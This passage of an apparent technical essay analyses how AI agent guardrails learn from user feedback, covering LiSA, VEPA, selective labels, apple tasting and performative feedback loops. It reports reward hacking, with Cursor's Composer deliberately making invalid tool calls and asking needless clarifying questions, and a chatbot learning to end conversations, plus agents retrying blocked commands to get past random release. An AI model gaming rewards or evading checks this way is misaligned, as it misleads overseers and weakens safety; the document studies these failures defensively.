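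Broad policies go wrong where similar cases need different answers. In one group of test cases, somebody told other people about an event that a man called Ben had attended. This was acceptable if the event was a public lecture, but not if it was a meeting of a fringe group with radical beliefs. LiSA looks for groups of similar cases that contain both answers, then uses a template to write local rules that list how the allowed cases differ from the refused ones. The guardrail's model receives up to two local rules, with the number of cases for and against each. If the search finds no usable broad policy or local rule, the original guardrail decides alone.

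### A gate that counts the evidence

A policy with one supporting report and no contradictions has a perfect record, and so does a policy with a hundred. To distinguish them, LiSA treats each broad policy's true accuracy as unknown and starts by assuming that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After s reports that support the policy and c that contradict it, the likely values follow a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an unknown proportion:

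accuracy ~ Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

The policy's score is a low quantile of this curve. With the 10% quantile, there is a 10% chance that the true accuracy is below the score. If no report contradicts the policy, the chance that its accuracy is below x is x^(s + 1). Setting this to 0.1 gives

score = 0.1^(1 ÷ (s + 1))

One supporting report gives the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, and ten give about 0.81.

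| Supporting reports | Contradicting reports | Share correct so far | Score (10% quantile) | Score (5% quantile) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 91% | 0.71 | 0.66 |

Kim and colleagues used the stricter 5% quantile and showed a policy to the guardrail's model only if it scored at least 0.55. A policy needs about five supporting reports to reach that score if there are no contradictions, seven if there is one, and 15 if there are five.

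The gate is looser than it looks from these numbers, because every mistake reported that day with the same correct answer (allow or block) counts as support for a new policy, even if the mistake is unrelated to it. Suppose users report in one day that the guardrail wrongly allowed seven actions and wrongly blocked one. A policy based on one of the seven would start with seven supporting reports and one contradicting report, which is enough to pass the gate immediately. A more careful developer would count only reports about cases the policy covers, and only those that arrive after the model has written it.

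Local rules don't go through the gate. A single report with the opposite answer is enough to make a group of cases mixed, so one wrong report can add a misleading local rule to the model's input.

### Results with clean and noisy reports

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on three sets of cases. PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+ cover whether sharing a piece of information is appropriate, and AgentHarm covers harmful behaviour by agents. The guardrail judged 50 cases a day for ten days on each privacy set, and 60 a day for five days on AgentHarm. At the end of each day, LiSA received the cases the guardrail had got wrong, with the correct answers. The researchers then scored it on held-back cases, 500 for each privacy set and 116 for AgentHarm.

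They compared LiSA with the unmodified guardrail and with three other kinds of memory. *AGrail* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of safety checks that a model revises as it works. Synapse stores past cases and retrieves similar ones. ReasoningBank stores general policies, and in this comparison it had no local rules or gate. The researchers had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, which were designed for longer tasks.

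The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse". They are averages over the three sets and five runs, with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the guardrail. For the last two columns, the researchers flipped some of the reported answers at random.

| Method | Clean reports | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
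| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| No adaptation | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

In the middle rows, ReasoningBank's general policies did better than Synapse's stored cases when reports were clean, because each policy applied to more situations. At 20% noise they did slightly worse, because a policy based on a wrong report can affect many later decisions, while a wrong stored case affects only decisions about very similar cases.

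With clean reports, removing LiSA's local rules lowered the score to 0.931, while removing the gate lowered it only to 0.959. The gate mattered much more with noisy reports. At 20% noise, LiSA scored 0.854 without a gate, 0.883 with a gate based on the share of correct reports, and 0.917 with the Beta gate. The quality of the policies also depended on the model that wrote them. When the small model wrote its own policies from clean reports, the score was 0.915, so a developer who uses the small model for this step to save money gives up much of the benefit.

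### What the simulation leaves out

In these experiments, the method receives a report of every mistake it makes, so the reporting probability is 100% and there are no silent harms. Reports are also much more frequent than in a real log. A guardrail that gets 18% of its cases wrong would receive nine reports from the first 50 cases, whereas the invented week produced two confirmed false allows from 100,000 calls.

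The noise is also unrealistic. Reports come only from the guardrail's mistakes, so a report with a flipped answer marks the wrong decision as correct. Real users instead complain about correct decisions, as in 50 of the 52 complaints about allowed calls in the invented week. Each answer also flips independently, so the errors don't concentrate on particular kinds of action.

Unreported harms can let a bad policy pass the gate even if every label is correct. Suppose half of an agent's uploads to outside services expose other people's records. The guardrail blocks 80 uploads, 40 of them safe, and users protest a quarter of the safe ones and a quarter of the unsafe ones. Experts review the 20 protests and confirm ten mistakes. If only confirmed mistakes enter the memory, as in LiSA, a policy of allowing these uploads has ten supporting reports. Nobody reports the leaks among uploads that went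 through, so nothing contradicts the policy. Its 10% quantile score is 0.81, although it is right only half the time, and more reports of the same kind would raise the score further. The developer can reduce this error by also recording the ten protests that the experts rejected, which contradict the policy and bring its score below 0.4.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe the simulation as a controlled stand-in for real use, where reports may also arrive late and an organisation's norms may change. All the cases are in English. They recommend the 0.55 threshold only as a starting point, to be adjusted for the quality of the feedback and how serious each kind of error is. Their mathematical results apply to parts of the method, not to the complete guardrail's decisions.

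### Rules that run as code

LiSA's policies are ordinary text, so two of them can conflict without anyone noticing until the model has to apply both. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a later system from some of the same researchers at Google, uses rules that run as code. A language model first describes each action in a form with fixed fields, such as the kind of data, the recipient and the authorisation. A rule might block any action that sends confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation. After each batch of feedback, another model proposes changes to the rules. A program rejects any change that would make two rules conflict, and tests the rest on past cases to find which mistakes they would fix and which correct decisions they would undo.

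A new rule takes effect after 13 supporting cases if nothing contradicts it, or about 32 if there is one contradiction. Because the gate uses the median of the Beta distribution, there is still a nearly even chance after 13 cases that the rule is wrong more than 5% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take 44 supporting cases.

The researchers combined three other benchmarks into one stream and revealed the correct answers for a random half of the cases. VEPA reached a macro-F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail. When they revealed answers for only 5% of cases, VEPA scored 0.79 and the best alternatives scored 0.74. These scores cover only the cases to which VEPA's active rules applied.

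The researchers also measured how often learning from new feedback caused new errors, by retesting cases that every method had judged correctly before the updates. After the updates, LiSA got 8.5% of them wrong and VEPA 3.8%. A developer who tests an update only on the reports that prompted it would miss these errors.

In another test, the researchers corrupted labels only for prompt injection, an attack that uses hidden instructions to try to take control of an agent. VEPA scored 0.83 and LiSA 0.78. Corrupting labels for one kind of harm is closer to systematic bias than flipping labels at random, but the researchers chose at random which cases received feedback, so no kind of harm went unreported.

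About half of the cases in these benchmarks are dangerous, which makes the scores hard to apply to ordinary traffic. A guardrail that wrongly refused 14% of safe actions could still get an F1 of around 0.86 on such a test. At that rate, it would block about 14,000 safe calls in the invented week. The actual number would probably be lower because most real calls are easier to judge than benchmark cases, but the benchmarks can't be used to estimate it.

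### Guardrails that do not wait for complaints

The original AGrail improves its checks without user reports. It uses two copies of the same language model. The first retrieves the checks stored for similar actions and revises them. The second deletes checks that are redundant or would block legitimate work, then carries out the rest, sometimes using a tool. For example, if an agent is about to move a file, the second copy might check whether the destination already has a file with the same name, which the move would overwrite.

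Luo and colleagues tested this on Mind2Web-SC, which contains safety rules for agents that use websites. Revising the checks during the test raised the score from 67.9% to 84.1% for GPT-4o-mini and from 95.6% to 99.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with having no memory. The smaller model's results varied a lot with the order of the cases. AGrail avoids the problem of missing complaints, but the model has to judge its own checks, so it cannot discover a local norm that nobody has told it about.

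A guardrail can also learn from what happens after an action. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues trained one in simulations of driving and online shopping. For each action the agent proposes, the guardrail estimates how close to failure the agent would come if the guardrail chose the safest available actions from then on. If it predicts a failure, it substitutes a safer action instead of just refusing.

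One shopping cart held seven items worth $469.89, but the user's budget was $50 and the agent could remove only five items before checkout. An agent without the guardrail removed cheap items first and ended up with $118.98 in the cart. No single removal looked dangerous, so a check that judged each one separately would have missed the problem. The guardrail stayed within budget for seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the small model it was built from and seven for GPT-4o, which had no special training.

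In the driving simulation, 77.3% of the guardrail's runs reached the goal safely, compared with 44.4% for a version trained on a language model's judgment of each action. But the guardrail overestimated its ability to recover, and flagged only 56% of the actions after which it could not prevent a failure.

This approach could catch some harms that users discover too late. A simulator could make a disk fail right after an agent deletes the backups, instead of four months later. But Pandya and colleagues note that the approach needs a simulator with reliable safety outcomes, which many agent tasks lack, and their guardrails work only for the definition of failure used in training. If that definition leaves out other people's privacy, the guardrail will not learn to protect it.

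### Training the agent on users' replies

User replies can also train the agent's own model, so that it proposes fewer bad actions in the first place. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do this without classifying the replies. In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the conversation again with the complaint added, and calculates how likely the model would now be to write each token (a word or part of a word) of its original answer:

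training signal = log (probability after seeing the reply ÷ probability before)

The signal is negative for the unwanted words after "YES", so training makes them less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing. The method is called self-distillation because the model with the user's reply in its context acts as the teacher for the same model without it.

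The researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B improved on all five of the main tests, including AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with another model's, where it rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Qwen3-4B improved more on that test, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but got worse at hard maths and coding questions. These results are more encouraging than those of Liu and colleagues, who also trained on WildChat feedback, but none of the five tests measures safety.

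In another experiment, Qwen3-4B learned to suit a simulated user who liked short, casual answers. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences, the model soon adapted to the new ones. An agent that adapts this quickly could also learn to skip a safety step because one user finds it annoying. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, and that their method cannot by itself tell benign signals from adversarial ones. A developer who trains an agent this way should therefore train the guardrail on separate labels that experts have checked, so that the same user replies do not weaken both the agent and the guardrail.

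### Who may tighten a check, and who may loosen it

Users notice an unnecessary block much more often than a harm the guardrail let through, so loosening a check should require more evidence than tightening it. LiSA supports separate thresholds for policies that allow actions and policies that refuse them. Kim and colleagues did not show that separate thresholds control the balance of errors, because most of the surviving policies in their simulation soon had high scores.

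How much worse an organisation considers a false allow than a false block suggests how far apart the requirements should be. If one false allow is as bad as 40 false blocks, the limit for an exception is again a one in 41 chance of danger. By the same Beta calculation, the developer needs 93 reviewed cases, all safe, to be 90% sure that the exception's chance of danger is below that limit. The cases should be a random sample of the actions the exception covers.

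One confirmed false allow may be enough reason to add a new blocking rule. The developer can run the proposed rule on the past week's calls and count how many safe ones it would have stopped. Preventing one dangerous call justifies up to 40 false blocks, or 400 if users report only a tenth of dangerous calls. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar precaution at Uber, where a guardrail first runs on real traffic without blocking anything. The company uses this period to find legitimate requests that its written rules don't cover.

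The developer also has to decide whose corrections count, and for whom. A reasonable principle is that people can accept risks only to things that are theirs.

| Who makes the correction | What they may tighten | What they may loosen |
|---|---|---|
| A user | Their own sessions, immediately; other people's after an expert confirms the report | Their own sessions, for actions that affect only their own files and accounts |
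| The owner of a shared repository or database | Everyone's actions on it | Everyone's actions on it, after expert review and within the organisation's policy |
| Staff responsible for the organisation's policy | Everyone's sessions | Everyone's sessions, after expert review, except for fixed prohibitions |
| An outsider whom an action affects | Everyone's sessions, after an expert confirms the report | Only the use of their own data, by giving consent |

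Even a user's right to tighten the guardrail needs a limit, because a mistaken or malicious report could otherwise stop everyone else's work. Any exception that loosens the guardrail should state its scope. For example, if a user lets the agent push to their private repository without asking, the exception should name that user and that repository, so that the next training run does not turn it into a general rule about pushing code.

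Some prohibitions should stay in force whatever users say. These could reasonably include bans on switching off the guardrail or its logs, sending passwords to outside services, and exposing outsiders' private records without a legal basis. The people responsible for these prohibitions may have good reason to revise them, but they should do so openly rather than through training data.

Fixed prohibitions also need to be enforced outside the model that learns from corrections. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, an organisation can give the classifier a "soft" rule against an action, but a developer's own allow rule can create an exception to it. If the organisation instead puts a deny rule in its centrally managed settings, Claude Code blocks the action before consulting the classifier, and the developer cannot override the rule.

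Claude Code also limits some permissions that users give for their own sessions. When a user turns on automatic checking, Claude Code drops any standing permissions known to let the agent run arbitrary code. Even if a user has turned off permission prompts, the agent must still ask before deleting the home directory. A shared project can include its own allow rules, but they take effect only after the user trusts the project in a separate step. Otherwise, whoever wrote the project could loosen the checks for everyone who opened it.

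If a recruiter objects 50 times because the guardrail stops the agent from sending applicants' files to an outside screening service, the developer should pass the objections to whoever is responsible for the privacy policy. The guardrail should keep blocking the transfers until that person changes the policy.

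## How a guardrail changes the data that trains it

As long as the guardrail blocks the recruiter's transfers, no applicant's file leaves the company, so the log gains no evidence about whether a transfer would have done harm. The recruiter may give up on the agent or switch the guardrail off. If the agent's developer trains it on users' reactions, the agent may stop proposing transfers. In each case, the guardrail's decisions change the data on which it is next trained, and this feedback loop can make a mistaken rule look correct for as long as it stays in force.

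### Blocked actions have no outcome

A judge who grants bail later finds out whether the defendant returns to court, but nobody finds out what a defendant who was refused bail would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses this example to explain why predictive models are hard to evaluate on court records. The records contain outcomes only for the defendants whom judges released, and these are not a random sample of all defendants.

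A guardrail's log has the same gap. If the guardrail allows an unfamiliar script, the script may delete something and the user may notice. If it blocks the script, nobody learns what the script would have done, so later events can't prove the block wrong. A user's protest is only an opinion about what would have happened, and in the invented week protests did not help distinguish false blocks from correct ones.

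More traffic does not provide feedback on the actions a system withholds. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The model displays a suggestion only when it is confident enough, so even at that volume, users never react to the suggestions it holds back.

Retraining on allowed actions alone can also make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which everything the model accepts turns out well. Retraining on those results pushes the model's one adjustable number to its maximum, because the data contain no rejected cases to counter the push.

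Differences in strictness between decision-makers can partly make up for missing outcomes. *The Selective Labels Problem* proposes a method called contraction, which relies on some judges releasing more people than others. A guardrail developer could do something similar if two comparable teams used different thresholds. The looser team's log would contain outcomes for some calls that the stricter team's guardrail would have blocked, but none for calls that both guardrails block.

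### The price of finding out

Theorists call this kind of learning apple tasting. *Apple tasting* (Long, Helmbold and Littlestone, 2000) studies a version in which a learner sees one apple at a time and accepts or rejects it. The learner finds out whether an apple was good only by accepting it. For a guardrail, accepting a bad apple corresponds to a false allow, and rejecting a good one corresponds to a false block.

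A learner that rejects every apple it expects to be bad may go on rejecting good ones forever. To find its mistakes, it has to taste some of these apples anyway. Suppose it does so with a small probability p. Over T apples, it takes at most about pT bad bites. A mistaken reason for rejecting apples survives about 1/p good apples before a taste exposes it, so M mistaken reasons waste about M/p good apples. The total, pT + M/p, is smallest when p = √(M ÷ T), which gives

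mistakes from limited feedback = 2√(T × M)

This agrees with the version of the 2000 paper's bound given in *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023). That version also adds the number of bad apples the learner would have accepted even with full feedback.

With 10,000 apples and four mistaken reasons, the best p is 2%. The learner takes up to 200 bad bites and wastes about 200 good apples, whereas a learner that was told whether each apple was good would have wasted four. With a million apples, the best p falls to 0.2%, but the total rises from about 400 mistakes to about 4,000. The total keeps growing with the number of apples, even though the learner explores less often.

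Learners make fewer mistakes than this on some problems. Raman and colleagues showed that, when labels are free of errors, the expected number of mistakes either stays constant, grows with √T or grows with T. The learner makes only one mistake if exactly one kind of apple is bad, because it can taste everything until it bites a bad one. If exactly one kind is good, it has to keep testing kinds it expects to be bad, so the mistakes grow with √T.

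The one-mistake strategy would make a terrible guardrail, because the one mistake could be a deleted customer database. The bounds count a false allow and a false block equally. If a false allow is as bad as 40 false blocks, the trade-off in the first example becomes 40pT + M/p. The best p then drops from 2% to about 0.3%, and the weighted total of errors rises to the equivalent of about 2,500 false blocks.

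The theory also assumes that allowing a call always reveals whether it should have been allowed. But users report few false allows, so if a guardrail lets through a few doubtful calls to learn from them, someone needs to inspect the results.

### Users change how they supervise

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the share passed 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose from 5% of turns to around 9%.

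Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action before it runs, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Some of the difference may also arise because people who dislike handing over control stop using the product before they reach 750 sessions.

The change affects a developer who trains on these signals even if users supervise the agent as well as before. Only sessions with permission prompts can produce denials, and the share of sessions without full automatic approval falls from about 80% to under 60%. The evidence also arrives later, because a denial stops a command before it runs, while an interruption may come after the command has deleted a file.

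Users often interrupted agents for reasons other than danger, so the rise in interruptions does not mean that agents became more dangerous. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. A guardrail that treated every interruption as a sign of danger would rate the same behaviour as more dangerous when an experienced user was watching.

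A fall in interventions is just as ambiguous. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. On Anthropic's public API, humans had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones. People may trust the agent more, or find it impractical to check every step of a long task. In both cases, human feedback is likely to be scarcer for the most complex work.

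Standing permissions, which let the agent run a whole class of commands without asking again, remove more of the evidence. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic counted 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% with rules for programs such as Python, which allow nearly as much because a script can do almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

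A standing permission can also turn one weak label into many. Suppose a user clicks "don't ask again" while the agent is running a harmless test, and the agent then runs 2,000 more commands under that permission. If the developer labels all of them as approved, one decision about a test produces 2,001 safe labels. A log should distinguish commands that a person approved from commands that ran automatically under a standing permission.

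The move to automatic checking by default changes the data further, because it removes most of the prompts that produced denials. The testers who saw planted commands caught so few of them that removing the prompts may reduce protection only slightly, but the developer loses a source of labels. Claude Code now returns to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The agent may also ask the user for permission after a single block. In both cases, the guardrail's decisions determine which calls a person judges. If the developer loosens the guardrail, users will see fewer prompts, and the log will contain fewer of the denials that might have shown the change to be a mistake.

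Users can also drop out of the data by bypassing the guardrail or switching it off. Anthropic reports that Gusto, a payroll company, adopted automatic checking because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks. A guardrail with many false blocks could push users to do the same. Suppose ten people made half of the 100 protests against false blocks in the invented week, and all ten switch the guardrail off. Protests fall to 50, and the guardrail appears to have improved although it has not changed.

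### Agents learn from the same reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process. The company releases a version, converts users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests the result for serious regressions. It can release a new version about every five hours. In live comparisons, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

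Composer also found ways to earn better rewards without doing better work. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so those examples carried no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

The other trick was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Asking is often the right thing to do, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking and write the code. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of turns with edits had started to fall sharply, and changed the reward.

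A guardrail could create a similar loophole. Suppose a developer leaves blocked calls out of the agent's training data because they have no outcome. An agent that expects to fail could then avoid a penalty by proposing an action the guardrail is sure to block. If the developer instead penalises every blocked call, the agent will learn to avoid safe actions that the guardrail wrongly blocks. Those actions will disappear from the log, along with the objections that might have exposed the error. A better rule is to penalise the agent only for blocks that a reviewer has confirmed were correct.

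*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes another unintended result in a chatbot trained to earn "love" reactions. Users often gave this reaction at the end of a conversation, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2% with moderate training and 2.8% with stronger training. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The more heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye when the user had only typed "ok". An agent that learned to close sessions early would leave users less time to correct it, so a guardrail developer who judged safety by the number of corrections would think the agent had become safer.

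Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to sustain in real use than in a simulation, because real users are trying to get work done and will object. In their view, each trick works like a bug report. This argument is convincing for failures that users can see, but less so for harms they don't notice. The rise of sycophancy in ChatGPT also showed that users may reward behaviour that is bad for them.

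Such fast updates can also make a guardrail's training data out of date. At one version every five hours, an agent could go through more than 30 versions in a week. A guardrail trained on last month's complaints would have learned from agents that are no longer in use.

### How an early difference in reports can persist

Predictive policing is the best-studied example of a system that influences its own training data. The software sends officers to areas with more recorded crime. The officers record the crime they find, and the software trains on the new records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball stands for a recorded crime in one of two areas, with one colour for each area. Each day, the officer goes to the area that matches a randomly drawn ball. If the officer finds a crime there,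 the ball is returned to the urn along with another of the same colour.

The same thing could happen to a team with limited time for expert review. Suppose a guardrail flags file deletions and database changes, and 10% of the flagged commands of each type are dangerous. Users have reported three dangerous deletions but only one dangerous database change, because a missing file is easier to notice. The team has time to review one command a day and chooses which type to review in proportion to the number of dangerous commands of each type confirmed so far.

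Deletions start with 75% of the reviews. If the next danger the team finds is a deletion, the counts become four and one, and deletions get 80% of the reviews. If it is a database change, the counts become three and two, and deletions get 60%. Finding a deletion is three times as likely, because the team looks at deletions three times as often. The average share after the next finding is therefore

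0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% = 75%

The same is true of every later finding, so the average never moves towards the correct share of 50%.

Individual teams would end up with very different shares of reviews going to deletions. If the danger rates are equal, the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution set by the starting counts, here Beta(3, 1). The chance that it falls below x is x³, so deletions have a 27% chance of ending up with more than 90% of the reviews and a 12.5% chance of ending up with less than half. If the starting counts had been 30 and 10, the share would usually settle between about 60% and 90%, so a longer history of biased reports makes the team more consistently wrong.

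Unequal danger rates lead to a more extreme result. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, officers find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to another, and eventually go only to the second. This would take a very long time with such a small difference. In the urn model, the larger count must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of the smaller count to the larger halves.

Larger differences matter much sooner. The researchers also ran the model for 1,000 simulated days with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, gradually removing old records. The model eventually sent every officer to the busier of two areas, even though that area had only 57% of their combined crime.

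Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports and the officers' findings count equally, the busier area gets about 60% of the visits under the paper's equations instead of the correct 57%, a much smaller error than with officers' findings alone. This assumes that residents report crime at its true rate. Agent users report missing files far more readily than leaked records, so their complaints would bring back the bias.

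Ensign and colleagues correct for the loop by discarding a larger share of the findings from places that get more attention. If deletions get 75% of the reviews, the team ignores three quarters of the dangerous deletions it finds and one quarter of the dangerous database changes. In 100 reviews, it would find about 7.5 dangerous deletions and 2.5 dangerous database changes, and keep about 1.9 of each. Propensity weighting has the same effect without discarding data. In simulations, the correction brought the urn model's estimates to the true crime rates. It also moved the predictions of PredPol, a commercial policing program, close to the true rates, though they remained noisy.

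Loops can also make users more alike. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 people choosing items with the help of a recommender. When the recommender trained only once, people's choices became slightly more alike and then returned to normal. When it retrained at every step on choices it had influenced, the choices kept becoming more alike, but people did not benefit more from them. The people who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose choices had moved closest to other people's. A guardrail shared by many organisations could similarly fit the majority's habits and serve a team with unusual rules badly.

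### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) works out when frequent retraining will eventually fix a feedback loop. The paper studies predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Retraining has settled when the model is already the best one for the data that result from its use, so another round would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on how much the data change when the model changes. Suppose a developer moves the guardrail's threshold by eight points. Users and agents respond, the data change, and the next round of training moves the threshold by four points. Later rounds move it by two points and then one, so the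 changes die out. Retraining would not settle if each change instead caused a larger one.

The formal condition is

ε < γ ÷ β

where ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how strongly the training loss responds to changes in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss favours a single best model. In plain words, the world must not react too strongly to the model, and training must not react too strongly to the world.

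Perdomo and colleagues give an example where retraining never settles. The true outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each retrained model fits the previous data perfectly but mispredicts the next round, so the predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A guardrail could behave like this if agents adapted quickly. A strict version blocks risky uploads, and agents stop attempting them. The next month's log contains only safe uploads, so retraining loosens the guardrail. The risky uploads then return, and the following month's retraining makes it strict again.

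Real guardrails probably do not meet the proof's conditions. The loss for a large neural network generally lacks the single sharp minimum that the proof needs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that retraining is not guaranteed to settle if any one of the assumptions fails. The original paper also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, but people who have stopped reading prompts will not start again just because the developer restores an earlier guardrail.

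A stable guardrail may still be a bad one. Perdomo and colleagues showed that a stable model must be close to the best possible one if the data depend only weakly on the model, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases in which the only stable model is the worst possible. Suppose a guardrail blocks every push to a shared repository and trains only on the outcomes of calls it allowed. No push succeeds, so no data contradict the rule, and each round of training produces the same guardrail, which still blocks every safe push.

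### Getting evidence about blocked actions

The easiest precaution is to log more about each decision. Chaney and colleagues advise developers of recommenders to record information about the system alongside users' behaviour. A guardrail's log should include the versions of the guardrail and the agent, the danger score, the threshold, and whether the final decision came from a person, a standing permission or the classifier. If chance played any part in the decision, the log should also include the probability, because developers will need it to correct for bias in the data later. The main drawbacks are the storage required and the risk to privacy, since a detailed log may contain users' confidential work.

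With shadow decisions, the current guardrail still decides which calls to allow while the developer records what a new one would have done, as in Uber's trial runs. This works well for testing a stricter guardrail, because the calls it would have blocked still run and have outcomes, but poorly for testing a looser one, because the extra calls it would have allowed never run. If there are 100 such calls, the developer learns that the two guardrails disagree on them but not which is right. Shadow decisions also require a second judgement for every call, which could double the cost of checking.

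The developer can run a blocked command in a sandbox with a copy of the files to find out what it would have done. In the earlier example, a sandbox could show that deleting the old branches would destroy work that existed nowhere else, but not whether the user had authorised the deletion. It also cannot reproduce a client's reaction to an email or a bank's response to a payment. Copies of real data need protection, and an elaborate copy of a company's systems is expensive to maintain.

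Randomised review can cover actions that a sandbox cannot reproduce, and it does not require letting any blocked call go ahead. Suppose an expert reviews a random 10% of the 480 calls that the guardrail blocked in the invented week. About 40 of those 48 calls would be false blocks, so the expert could estimate that roughly 70% to 93% of all blocks were mistakes.

The guardrail can also pass some live cases to a person before deciding. In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues study a learner that gets feedback only when it declines to classify a case. Passing a case to a person makes the user wait, so the developer needs to choose these cases carefully. *Efficient Algorithms for Contextual Apple Tasting with Log-Loss* presents a method that uses the learner's uncertainty to decide when to explore. A team could likewise review uncertain blocks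 more often, but it should give every kind of blocked action some chance of review, because otherwise it would never find the guardrail's confident mistakes.

The most direct remedy is to let some blocked actions through at random. According to Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, a developer can learn the best policy from selective labels if the existing policy makes some decisions at random. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019) points out that releasing defendants by a coin flip would be unethical, but that learning only requires every kind of case to have some chance of release, which can be small.

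For a guardrail, even a small chance is too much if nobody can undo the action. Suppose the 480 blocked calls divide as follows, and the guardrail releases 5% of each group:

| Type of blocked call | Safe | Dangerous | Calls released | Dangerous calls released |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to reverse | 280 | 20 | 15 | 1 |
| Irreversible | 120 | 60 | 9 | 3 |

In the first row, the team gets 15 outcomes a week and about one harm, which it can undo. Someone should inspect all 15 results so that the harm doesn't go unnoticed. In the second row, the experiment would cause about 150 irreversible harms a year, such as emails that expose clients' records. The guardrail should never release these calls at random, however useful the data would be.

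Random release also lets an agent get a blocked command through by retrying it, if the guardrail chooses again at random on each attempt. An agent that tried the same command 20 times, with a 5% chance of release each time, would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. The guardrail should choose once for each action and repeat that answer if the agent tries again or changes only the wording of the command.

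Because the team must not release irreversible actions at random, it will never have a fair sample of their outcomes, and reweighting cannot make up for that. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail with selective labels, even when no hidden factors influenced the decisions, and proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree. If five reviewers independently say that the agent should not send a password file to an outside address, the developer can label the call dangerous without sending anything. If the reviewers disagree, the call should stay blocked and unlabelled until the staff responsible for the policy decide on a rule.

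## Testing the guardrail against independent labels

Suppose a developer retrains the guardrail on the invented week's protests, and the new version allows every kind of call users had protested. The guardrail had blocked 120 such calls, 100 safe and 20 dangerous. In the next, otherwise identical week, all 120 protests disappear. The 20 dangerous calls go through, but users report only a tenth of such calls, so they add two complaints. Total complaints fall from 172 to 54, while false allows double from 20 to 40.

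Training on complaints teaches a guardrail to avoid complaints, so a fall in complaints is weak evidence of improved safety. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, has the same problem with user reports. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports only a weak correlation between confirmed reports and the share of views that were of content violating the site's policies.

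To test the guardrail, the developer needs audit labels, which are judgements by qualified reviewers on cases chosen without regard to whether anyone complained.

### A test in five steps

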